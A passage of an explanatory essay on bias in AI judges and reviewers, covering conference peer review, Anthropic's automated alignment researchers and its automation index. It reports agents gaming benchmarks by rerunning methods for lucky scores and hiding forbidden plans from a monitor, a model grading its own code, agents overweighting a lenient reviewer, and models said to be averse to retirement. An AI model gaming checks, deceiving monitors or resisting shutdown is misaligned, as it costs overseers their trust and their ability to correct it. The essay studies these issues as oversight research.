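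Li and colleagues mention self-preference as a precedent for their result, but the result fits a general preference for machine-written text. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites a similar finding, in which language models preferred descriptions written by language models to human descriptions of the same items. If reviewers have this general preference, an author would benefit from using any capable model, and switching to a reviewer from another developer would not much help an author who writes without AI. Three topics are too few to rule out a small additional preference for text from the reviewer's own model family.

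### The four groups at real conferences

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for the same preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. ICLR is the most useful of the three because it publishes rejected papers with their reviews, while almost all the papers in the data from the other two were accepted.

Authors and reviewers didn't have to state whether they had used AI, so the researchers estimated it from word frequencies. Their method treats each text as a mixture of a human vocabulary and a model's, and finds the model's share that makes the text most probable. They counted a text as AI-assisted if this share exceeded 15%. At ICLR 2025, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews met this threshold.

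The average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025 were as follows.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews give higher scores than human reviews to both kinds of paper, but the increase is 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. Human reviewers rate AI-assisted papers 0.97 points lower than other papers, which they give an average of 5.12. AI-assisted reviews score those other papers 0.25 points higher than human reviewers do. If the two effects added up, AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted reviews would average 5.12 − 0.97 + 0.25 = 4.40. Their actual average is 4.78.

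Sharma and colleagues estimated the interaction with a regression that also adjusts for the research area:

rating = baseline + a × (AI-assisted paper) + b × (AI-assisted review) + c × (both) + research area

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, so c is the extra leniency when both apply. The estimate of c was 0.376, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.221 to 0.532. It depends on the 685 pairs, out of about 74,000, in which both the paper and the review were AI-assisted.

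The 0.38 interaction could come from AI-assisted reviewers favoring AI-assisted papers. It could also come from human reviewers marking down papers that sounded machine-written, while AI-assisted reviewers judged every paper on its merits. Either way, AI-assisted reviews rated AI-assisted papers 0.59 points lower than human ones, whereas the simulated reviewers rated them higher.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

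The four averages come from different papers, and the AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those with human reviews. Sharma and colleagues therefore took the 10,945 ICLR papers with at least one review of each kind and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average AI-assisted rating. The difference averaged 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for the others. The extra advantage for AI-assisted papers had shrunk to 0.096 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

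Even this comparison can mislead if reviewers' leniency depends on how good a paper is. To check, the researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. When the score in the set-aside review was 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews rated the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For better papers, the gap almost disappeared. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest.

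About 52% of the AI-assisted papers in the comparison were in the weakest group, against 28% of the others. As a rough calculation, suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in that group and nothing to any other paper. The AI-assisted papers then gain 0.23 points on average and the others 0.12. The difference of 0.11 is close to the 0.096 that the researchers measured, even though the reviewers in this example ignore whether a paper was written with AI.

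The same calculation gives a result far below 0.376. Most of the original effect disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, before they sorted papers by quality. That part of the effect therefore probably came from other differences between the papers that received each kind of review. Sharma and colleagues put more weight on the excess of weak AI-assisted papers than their figures support.

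The same comparison within each quality group showed no statistically significant differences. The differences were 0.04 points for the weakest papers, 0.08 and −0.09 for the two middle groups, and 0.37 for the strongest, which included only 29 AI-assisted papers. With groups this small, the comparison could easily miss a modest bias. The ordinary regression, which compares different papers, still gave a statistically significant interaction of about 0.5 for papers of middling quality.

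The researchers also cite accepted papers at ICLR, where the interaction was 0.134 and no longer reliable. However, its confidence interval, −0.120 to 0.387, includes the original 0.376. Accepted papers are also a poor test for unfair ratings, because the ratings helped decide which papers were accepted. The main text reports similar null results for NeurIPS and ICML, but the appendix lists a reliable interaction of 0.183 at NeurIPS 2025, on a scale of 1 to 6. The estimates for NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2025 were also positive, but not reliable.

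The field data are therefore good evidence that most of the apparent favour at ICLR had other causes, but they don't rule out a remaining effect of perhaps a tenth of a point.

### Reviews that give every paper a 6 or a 7

People who write reviews with AI still choose the ratings themselves. To see how a model would rate papers alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of papers from the 2025 conferences, using each conference's own guidelines. At ICLR, GPT-4o used only a narrow part of the scale, a pattern called rating compression, and gave nearly every paper between 6 and 7 regardless of what human reviewers thought of it.

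A judge that scores within a narrow range can appear to show favouritism, as two of the judges of story constraints did. GPT-4o rated AI-assisted ICLR papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did and other papers 1.62 points higher, a gap of 0.63. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5, favouring neither group, would produce the same gap if human ratings averaged 4.25 for the AI-assisted papers and 4.88 for the others. Among accepted papers, where human ratings differ much less between the two groups, the gap was −0.04 at ICLR. In the samples from NeurIPS and ICML it was 0.03 and 0.02.

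Uniform leniency is easier to correct than compression. If a reviewer rated every paper exactly one point higher than people do, a conference could raise its threshold by a point and make the same decisions. But no threshold can separate the good papers from the bad when a reviewer gives almost all of them the same rating.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, after giving it an example paper for each possible rating and telling it to be critical. Its ratings averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers. Papers with a human average of 3.5 got ratings 2.48 points higher from GPT-5-mini, while those with a human average of 7.5 got slightly lower ones. It also gave a rating of 5 or higher to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. Nearly all accepted papers had received at least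 a 5 from human reviewers.

The instructions had a large effect on how generously GPT-5-mini rated papers. Without the example papers, 66% of its ratings were 8s. When the researchers told it to be a tough evaluator, only 7% were 8s and 73% were 6s, so the ratings were even more concentrated on a single score.

Machine-written reviews at real conferences seem to show less of this leniency. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares 9,000 reviews from ICLR 2026 that a detector classed as entirely machine-written with 9,000 human ones, all about papers on language models. The machine-written reviews gave an average rating of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13, a much smaller gap than GPT-4o's. Many reviewers may have changed the model's rating or told it what to conclude, using it mainly for the wording.

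Leniency also varies between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 21 of 50 by Qwen, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. Gemini was generally the most lenient. The OpenAI and Claude models gave ratings close to those of human reviewers for rejected papers and ordinary acceptances, but rated the papers chosen for talks lower than people did. All three still used a narrower range of ratings than human reviewers, even though some were less lenient than earlier models.

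A model can even be too strict if its task changes. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it to decide as an area chair. It accepted 19.1% of the papers, while the real area chairs accepted 46.5%. Yet among papers with the same ratings, those whose real area chairs wrote their reports with AI assistance had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. The researchers suggest that area chairs may use AI more often for acceptances, which mostly require a summary, and write rejections themselves.

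### How both studies can be right

In the simulation, a model came up with the idea for each AI paper, wrote the whole paper and made up the results. The AI-assisted papers at ICLR may contain real research by people who used a model to improve their English. The reviewers also differ, since DeepSeek-R1 set every score in the simulation, while a person submitted each review in the field data. If a reviewer decides on a 4 and has a model write up the reasons, the review counts as AI-assisted even though the model's preferences didn't affect the score.

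The studies also use different baselines to measure favouritism. Li and colleagues asked whether an AI reviewer rates AI papers above human papers on the same topics, while Sharma and colleagues asked whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers more than human reviews do. If polishing a paper raises its scores equally in both kinds of review, the second comparison will show no difference. The 0.25-point rise in DeepSeek's scores in the polishing experiment is therefore compatible with an interaction close to zero at ICLR.

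Detection errors may also hide some of the effect. Sharma and colleagues based their model vocabulary on text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they probably counted papers written with Claude or Gemini as human. Such errors make the AI-assisted and human groups look more alike.

Neither study is a good test of self-preference. In the simulation, author and reviewer came from the same model family, but DeepSeek wrote every AI paper, so only the small comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini can distinguish a preference for DeepSeek's writing from a preference for AI writing in general. In the field data, nobody knows which model an author or reviewer used. GPT-4o's reviews come closest to a good test, because the detector was best at finding text by GPT models, and GPT-4o was no more lenient towards the text the detector flagged in accepted papers. But those papers only had some GPT wording in them and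 weren't written by GPT-4o.

### Several authors and several reviewers

A better test is to have several models write papers and have each model review all of them. Researchers had already done this with chat answers to measure preference within model families. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) uses this design with three AI agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code. The agents went from an idea through experiments to a finished paper, and each agent scored all 117 papers.

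Scores depended more on which agent was reviewing than on whether it was reviewing its own work. Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Claude Code 3.95, while Kimi Code was more lenient than either. Claude Code gave its own papers an average of 4.6, Codex's 4.0 and Kimi Code's 3.2. Kimi Code gave its own papers an average of 5.0, but gave another agent's papers a higher average. If each agent reviewed only its own papers, the scores would therefore differ widely between agents even if none of them favoured itself.

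As with the chat answers, these averages mix self-preference with quality. Claude Code's papers may have been the best, and Kimi Code could have overrated its own papers without ranking them first. When Chae and colleagues matched research proposals by their blind scores, the true author made no reliable difference. Without such matching, separating self-preference from quality requires an independent measure of quality.

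*LeMat-Synth* (2025) measures self-preference against human scores on a narrower scientific task, extracting the steps for making a material from published papers. Four models each extracted the information and scored all the models' extractions, and people scored the extractions too. Gemini 3 Flash scored its own work 1.28 points above the others' work, but adjusting for the human scores reduced this gap to 0.44 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 showed almost no self-preference, and DeepSeek-V3.2, if anything, scored its own extractions more harshly. The DeepSeek result is consistent with the simulated conference, where DeepSeek-R1 rated DeepSeek's papers no more favorably than the other reviewers did.

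Judges of AI-written reviews show little family preference either. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted on whether an AI reviewer had found them. When the judges disagreed, the one from the reviewer's own family was outvoted in about a quarter of cases, compared with the third expected if all three were outvoted equally often. The study found no sign that judges gave their own family extra credit. This comparison can't detect whether all three judges are too generous to AI reviews, which is the kind of shared bias that the simulation suggests for papers.

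*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a bias within a model family, but its figures measure the judge's accuracy, not whether it favours its own family. GPT-5.4 judged individual points from reviews, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of scientists. For points written by GPT-5.2, its verdicts were more accurate on correctness (90.0%, against 85.3% for all AI reviews) and less accurate on significance (52.5% against 59.4%). To measure favour, the researchers would need to count how often GPT-5.4's mistakes benefited the GPT-5.2 reviewer and compare that with how often they benefited reviewers from other families.

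## Using AI systems to review AI research

AI developers also use language models to review research that may never go to a conference, partly because there is so much of it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. AI agents that test a new idea every couple of hours add to the backlog, and the obvious way to clear it is to have another model review the work.

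### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did some alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong).

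Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read earlier work and the other agents' results, picked a method, and described it in a short paper before running anything. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the trained model on several benchmarks:

closed fraction = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

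If the untrained model scores 0.40 and the trained one 0.70, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. For fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08, the geometric mean is 0.27, while the ordinary average is 0.36, so a method can't do well by improving scores on only some of the benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one more benchmark from them entirely. On that benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

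Language models still acted as judges at several points. One Opus 4.8 monitor read each method's code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another compared the short paper with the code. Some benchmarks used a language model to grade free-form answers. The researchers also tested the best methods with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and scored these conversations. After the runs, Opus 4.8 reviewed the logs that a monitor had flagged and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases.

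Self-preference had little chance to distort the main scores, because the Claude judge was grading answers from small Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma and Olmo models. It could have affected the monitors, though, because Opus 4.8 was checking code written by Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 is lenient towards its own code, or overlooks tricks it would judge acceptable, the true number of cheats is higher than 39. In eight of the 39, the model tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The most common kind, with 26 cases, was rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

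People chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each one, while programs and models judged the individual methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's blog, shows how much damage such benchmarks can miss. The rules disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but each ability test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a method could lower a score by up to roughly 11 to 13 points without being disqualified. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults.

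Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also scored ideas from 28 human researchers on the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Self-preference can't explain much of this difference, but the comparison was uneven in other ways. The human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best score from roughly 150 methods, and because the scores are noisy, luck probably inflated it.

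The comparison of novelty is more open to bias because no program can measure novelty. In an extra experiment, a language model rated each method's novelty, and the agents could proceed only with methods it rated highly. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41. The judge may have favoured ideas written by a model, but even an unbiased judge would give high scores to methods it had selected for scoring highly. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

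### An automation index rated by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of research Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages.

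Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The usual form of self-preference does not apply, because the rater decides who did the work rather than how good it was, but a related bias is possible. A message like "got the data loader working with Claude" could describe a task that Claude led or one where it helped a little, and a rater that tends to credit Claude would raise the total. If that tendency stayed the same from February to August, it would distort the 26% figure more than the finding that the share rose steeply.

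People who know the tasks could check the index by rating a random sample of them without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor figures of this kind. One outside assessment is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), its main finding is that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding measures speed, not the share of work that Claude leads, so it can't confirm the ratings. Outside readers also can't retrace METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

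The September figures also show that people see little of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents worked at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic system flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, so people read about one in every one or two million. This monitoring looks for dangerous actions and does not grade research, but there would be the same shortage of people to check an AI reviewer's work.

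### Two papers that human and AI reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished human-written papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. For each question, a researcher who had co-written the human paper, and so knew the subject unusually well, graded the agent's paper on a conference scale from 1 to 6. The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

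The agents also had AI reviewers. A copy of the model reviewed each draft, seeing only the finished paper and a review form, and never recommended acceptance. Of three outside review tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two were far more critical. Both agents gave too much weight to the lenient tool and cited its verdict in their final reports.

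The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For the second paper, both the human author and the agent's own review objected that a few failed statistics don't prove there is no useful signal. But the AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

Opus 4.8 showed no sign of favouring its own papers here, since it kept rejecting them. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. They would have needed to include good papers to find out whether the AI reviewers could judge quality.

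The human reviewers may also have favored their own approach, because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. For this reason, the researchers published the reviews and invited other experts to judge. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which readers can check without expertise.

### Three faults that look alike

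A model that reviews its own weak paper and recommends acceptance may be showing self-preference, favouring the paper because it is its own work. It may instead be lenient to nearly all weak papers, as GPT-4o was when it gave almost every conference paper a 6 or a 7. Or the paper may contain a mistake that the model is also prone to make when reviewing, so it judges the reasoning to be sound.

When a model gives a high score to a weak paper it wrote, it may be favouring its own work, grading all papers leniently, or missing a mistake it also made as the author. Having it judge other papers helps to tell these explanations apart. If it gives a lower score to an equally weak paper by another model, it was favouring its own work. If it scores weak papers highly whoever wrote them, it is lenient. To test for a shared mistake, researchers can put the same mistake into a paper by someone else and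 see whether the judge still misses it.

The remedies differ as well. Hiding who wrote a paper can reduce self-preference but can't make a judge better at detecting statistical errors. Better instructions or a higher threshold may correct leniency, as long as the judge still gives better papers higher scores. Shared mistakes need a source of information the judge lacks, such as a test result or a reviewer who makes different mistakes.

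### What a bias of 0.2 points does

In the experiment of Chae and colleagues with research proposals, telling judges that a proposal was their own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10. How much this matters depends on how noisy the reviews are. Assume that each score is the proposal's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and

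chance that the judge's own proposal wins = Φ((quality difference + bias) / 1.41)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With equally good proposals and a bias of 0.2, the judge's own proposal wins 55.6% of the time instead of 50%. If it is 1 point worse, the bias raises its chance from 24.0% to 28.6%.

The bias does modest harm in a single decision. If two proposals are equally good, favoring the judge's own loses no quality, though it is unfair to the other author. When the judge's own proposal is 1 point worse, noise alone causes 24 wrong choices per hundred, and the bias adds about five more.

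The developer could average four reviews per proposal from the same judge, which would halve the standard deviation of the noise if the errors are independent, but would leave the bias unchanged. The worse proposal would then win 7.9% of the time without the bias and 12.9% with it. The judge would make fewer mistakes in total, but the bias would now cause more than a third of them. Between equally good proposals, the judge's own would win 61% of the time.

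Strict selection also magnifies the effect. Suppose all proposals are equally good, and the developer keeps only those that score at least 2 points above their true quality. About 2.3% of other authors' proposals would pass by luck, compared with 3.6% of the judge's own, a rate more than 50% higher.

Repeated selection can build up a large imbalance from a small bias. Imagine a pool of equally good ideas, half of them from the judge's own model. In each round, the judge compares random pairs, and the winners supply the ideas for the next round. If p is the share of ideas from the judge's model, each round changes it by

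p × (1 − p) × (2 × 0.556 − 1)

The share of ideas from the judge's own model rises from 50% to 53% after one round and to about 76% after ten, even though the ideas are all equally good. The bias reduces quality in the long run if other models would have contributed ideas that the judge's model tends to miss.

Training on a judge's verdicts has a similar effect. Over many thousands of comparisons, random errors largely cancel out, but a constant bias pushes the trained model in the same direction every time.

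The figure of 0.2 applies only when the prompt reveals who wrote the proposal, so the easiest safeguard is to leave authorship out of the prompt. The bias that comes from the text itself would remain, and it is harder to remove.

### Comparing the safeguards

The following table shows which of the three faults each safeguard could reduce.

| Safeguard | Favouring one's own work | Leniency to weak work | Shared mistakes |
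|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the wording | Partly | No | No |
| Steering the judge's activations | Partly, with side effects | Not by design | No |
| A judge from another model family | Mostly, though it may favour AI text in general | Depends on the judge | Only where its mistakes differ |
| A fresh context | Removes the effect of rating one's own earlier turn | No | No |
| Mechanical checks | Yes, for whatever they measure | Yes, for whatever they measure | Yes, for whatever they measure |
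| Human ratings of a sample | Reveal it in a large sample | Reveal it in a small sample | Reveal them if the raters know better |

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether judges favour their own wrong answers less when rewording makes those answers harder to recognise. Five models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in both orders, and the researchers dropped any verdict that changed with the order.

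In one experiment, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. In tests with four more judges, the share of correct verdicts on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong rose from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2 and from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small. Both judges still picked their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

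Thirty annotators compared 500 of the answers with and without the synonyms and found no difference in quality. Judgments also changed more when the altered answer was the judge's own than when it was another model's. If the synonyms had simply made the answers worse, the two changes should have been about equal.

The synonyms had only a small effect on self-recognition, at least for the additional judges. Kimi K2's accuracy at picking out its own answers fell from 67.0% to 65.9%. That drop is hardly enough to explain the change in its verdicts, unless the judge uses weak clues that the recognition test doesn't detect. The synonyms may also have worked by making the text less familiar.

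Reducing a judge's bias may not make it more accurate, because making its own answer less attractive leads to new mistakes when that answer is right. Over all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, but it fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, whose own answer was correct in 66% of its comparisons. Mahbub and Feng consider the method safe when a judge rightly prefers its own answer, but their table suggests otherwise for the strongest of their original judges.

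The researchers next tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer. Both answers were then in the judge's words, but self-recognition and unearned self-preference increased. The researchers conclude that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with.

This explains why some preference remained, but not why it grew. If style had favoured the judge's own answer and beliefs stayed the same, equalising the style should have reduced the preference. A judge that disagrees with an answer may paraphrase it badly, for example by dropping the evidence that made it convincing. The reported human ratings cover the synonyms. To check the paraphrases, the researchers could have had an outside model rewrite both answers and compared the results.

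Another test paired each answer with a reason from the other side. The three stronger models were more likely to choose the rival's correct option when the reason for it was in their own words. Their beliefs therefore did not fully determine their verdicts, which could also change with the wording or quality of the reason. The two weaker models showed the opposite effect.

Rewriting also helped with programs, where tests can confirm that the behaviour stays the same. After another model restyled each judge's own faulty programs, Llama 3.3 70B's share of correct verdicts in comparisons with GPT-4o rose from 39% to 50%, while Llama 3.1 70B's stayed at 37%.

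Two of the three judges that Roytburg and colleagues re-tested on the reading questions showed no favouritism to begin with, so better verdicts don't prove that favouritism has gone down.

In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Roytburg and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by changing a judge's activations (steering), as Ackerman and Panickssery had done with claims of authorship. Mahbub and Feng write that steering flipped roughly half of the correct verdicts in which a judge had favoured its own answer, but the percentages they quote for this, 0.47% and 0.93%, don't match that description.

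If the description is right, steering would cause a strong judge to make more errors than it corrects. Suppose the judge's own answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs and it gets all 80 right. Flipping half of those judgments would create 40 new errors, while the other 20 pairs contain at most 20 errors to correct. Steering is also unavailable to anyone who uses a closed model through its API. For now, it is more useful for studying where the bias comes from.

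Mahbub and Feng recommend that a model not judge its own output and that several decisive judges vote, but they don't test either proposal. They also warn that a model may miss some cheating when it monitors its own kind. Anthropic's automated research used this arrangement, with Opus 4.8 checking the code and logs of Opus 4.8. A monitor from another developer would be a simple addition.

An outside judge has no work of its own to favour, but it may favour text by AI over text by people. In the simulated conference, reviewer models from three developers all preferred the AI papers. An outside model may also be a weaker judge than the author, if the author is the strongest model available. Models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so a judge from another family gives less protection against shared mistakes than one might expect.

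How many errors a panel misses also depends on how it combines its verdicts. Suppose that three judges each miss a certain kind of error 30% of the time. A majority vote would miss 21.6% of these errors if the judges' misses are independent, and 30% if they all miss the same ones. Sending a paper to a person whenever any judge objects would reduce the share missed to 2.7% if the misses are independent, but it would still be 30% if they are identical. This rule also takes more human time. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of sound papers, independently of the others, people would have to review 27% of the sound papers.

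Opening a new conversation takes almost no effort and avoids the inflated ratings that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated patches they had just written. Both research systems described above do this in some form. The automated alignment researchers start a new session for every method, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues sent their drafts to a copy that could see only the finished paper. The consistent rejections in that study fit the idea that separation makes a reviewer stricter, but the study did not compare them with grades given in the original conversation. A fresh copy also has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the draft.

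Mechanical checks, such as benchmark scores and test results, are the strongest safeguard against self-preference where they exist, because they don't depend on who did the work. But an agent that submits the same method many times can get a high score by luck, and one that trains on data resembling the test can raise its score without fixing the fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to prevent both problems. They also found that gains on a single benchmark did not carry over to others. The losses in instruction-following show that a method can pass a check and still make a model worse at something the check doesn't measure.

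**Human ratings of a sample.** People can rate some of the work and compare their scores with the judge's. The sample size determines which biases they can detect. Assume again that every score, human or AI, has noise of 1 point. The gap between the two scores for one paper then has a standard deviation of 1.41. The average gap over 50 papers measures the judge's general leniency to within about 0.2 points (one standard error), which is easily enough to detect a judge that scores 1.5 points too high.

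Measuring self-preference requires comparing two such gaps, one for the judge's own papers and one for other authors' papers. With n papers in each group, the standard error is 2/√n. Reducing it to 0.1, low enough to detect a bias of 0.2, takes 400 papers per group, which is far too many when an expert needs days to assess each one. Developers can more easily measure the effect of an authorship label by showing the judge the same papers labeled once as its own and once as another author's, which requires no human ratings.

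The sample should also be random. The 50 cases a week that reach people at Anthropic are the ones automatic systems rank highest. Reviewing them helps catch serious incidents, but it can't show how many problems those systems missed.

Human raters disagree with one another, too. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

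### Why alignment research is the hard case

The automated researchers at Anthropic worked on faults that benchmarks already measure. Much of alignment research has no such benchmarks. A researcher may have to decide whether a result in a small model applies to a much larger one, or whether a test for deception would catch a new kind. No program gives the answer to such questions, and the next model may be in use before anyone learns it.

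In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on such questions will contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The developer would then believe that the next model is safe when it is not. They argue that this danger remains even if the AI doesn't sabotage the research. It doesn't depend on self-preference either, because an agent and its reviewer could both be impartial and still share the mistaken assumption behind an experiment.

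Most of the safeguards are weakest here, where no mechanical checks exist. Human raters can't supply a reliable reference verdict if they would miss the same error as the model judging the work, and judges from other model families may miss it too. Changing the wording or opening a fresh context doesn't address this problem.

Self-preference is also harder to measure in research review. Without a reference verdict, researchers can't tell whether a judge prefers its own unlabelled proposals because of bias or because they are better.

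One response is to use the research that can be checked to develop better ways of checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes that automated researchers do a large amount of empirical work on methods for evaluating both finished research and the process behind it. For example, researchers could plant errors in alignment papers and count how many a reviewer finds, as others have done with papers in astrophysics and machine learning. This would measure leniency and some shared mistakes on realistic material, but only for the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

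Chen, Wen and Kirchner face the same limit with faults in models. An agent can't reduce a fault that has no benchmark, and some faults may be too rare in today's models for anyone to have built one. They suggest a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a full test, and a model that predicts which faults a new system is likely to have. The tool depends on somebody noticing the fault first. The predictive model could be tested on earlier generations of models, by checking whether it predicts faults that researchers have since found, but that test couldn't cover faults that everyone has missed.

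## Whether self-preference is evidence of self-interest

When a model judge passes its own faulty program, or raises a proposal's score because the proposal is labelled as its own in the prompt, it behaves much like a person protecting their work. People who do this often want something from the work's success, such as money or a reputation, so the model may seem to have a stake in its work too. If it did, developers would face a harder problem than bias, because the judge might be fair in a test and favour itself when the verdict had consequences.

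### What the inference needs

Inferring self-interest from self-preference requires three conditions. The judge must represent the work as its own, it must stand to gain if the work does well, and its preference must depend on that gain. The preference should therefore weaken when nothing is at stake and reverse when a win would harm the model.

In some experiments, the judge probably meets the condition of knowing which text is its own. Several recent models can pick their own text out of a pair, and some experiments identify the judge's text with a label or by placing it in an earlier turn. But a judge could sort texts by author using style alone, without connecting the author to anything it wants.

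In ordinary judging, a model has no obvious gain from favoring its own output. It returns a letter or a number, a program records it, and the conversation ends. The model keeps no memory of its verdict and never learns which model came out ahead. Whatever it decides, it starts the next conversation with the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). To care about the outcome, it would need a persistent interest, meaning a stake that lasts beyond the conversation in which it makes the judgement.

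A judge's lack of memory makes it doubtful that the judge has such an interest, but doesn't rule it out. A person with severe amnesia still has interests, and someone who writes a will cares about events they will never see. A model's weights could likewise contain a stable tendency to work towards some outcome in every conversation. To count as self-interest, that tendency would have to benefit the same party each time, but Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured whichever name the system prompt gave it.

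The identity experiments can't rule out self-interest, because a model could act out of self-interest while being wrong about which model it is. Similarly, an amnesiac who wrongly believes he is his neighbour might guard the neighbour's savings out of self-interest. The experiments do show that one line in a prompt was enough to change which model was favoured, which is evidence against a standing interest in the success of GPT-4o in particular.

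It is easier to identify what a judge could gain from preferring its own style when developers train a new model on its verdicts, because the new model will pick up some of that style. But the style would spread whether or not anything in the judge aimed to spread it.

Some people think that current models care about what happens to them after a conversation. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and that newer ones are less so. She wrote the essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, but it is unfinished and the group's founders did not review it. It opens with Claude Opus 4 describing "a tightening" at the thought of ending, which a model could write because it has learned how people write about death. Even if this aversion is real, it does not show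 why a judge favours its own work. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 was biased against itself when it chose between models by their benchmark scores, though it favoured poems under its own name.

### Four readings of the same bias

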